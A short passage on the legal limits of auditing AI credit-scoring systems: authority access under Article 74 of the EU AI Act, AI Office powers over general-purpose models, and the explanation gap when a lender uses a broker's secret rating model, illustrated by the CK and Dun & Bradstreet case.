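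Some recent rules provide access of this kind, but mainly to public authorities. Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities access to the documentation of high-risk systems and the data used to develop them. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The high-risk requirements they would check against have the same postponed start date as the other duties. The 2026 amendments also gave the EU's AI Office powers to demand information and run evaluations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but these powers apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, not to a lender's credit score.

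Even an auditor with full access to the lender may lack part of the explanation. If the broker's rating comes from a secret model, the lender knows the rating and its weight but not the features behind it. CK's phone company was in this position because Dun & Bradstreet had produced the assessment. Her right to an explanation was useful partly because she could enforce it against Dun & Bradstreet. An applicant whose lender buys a rating would also need the broker to explain it, and an auditor would need access to both companies.
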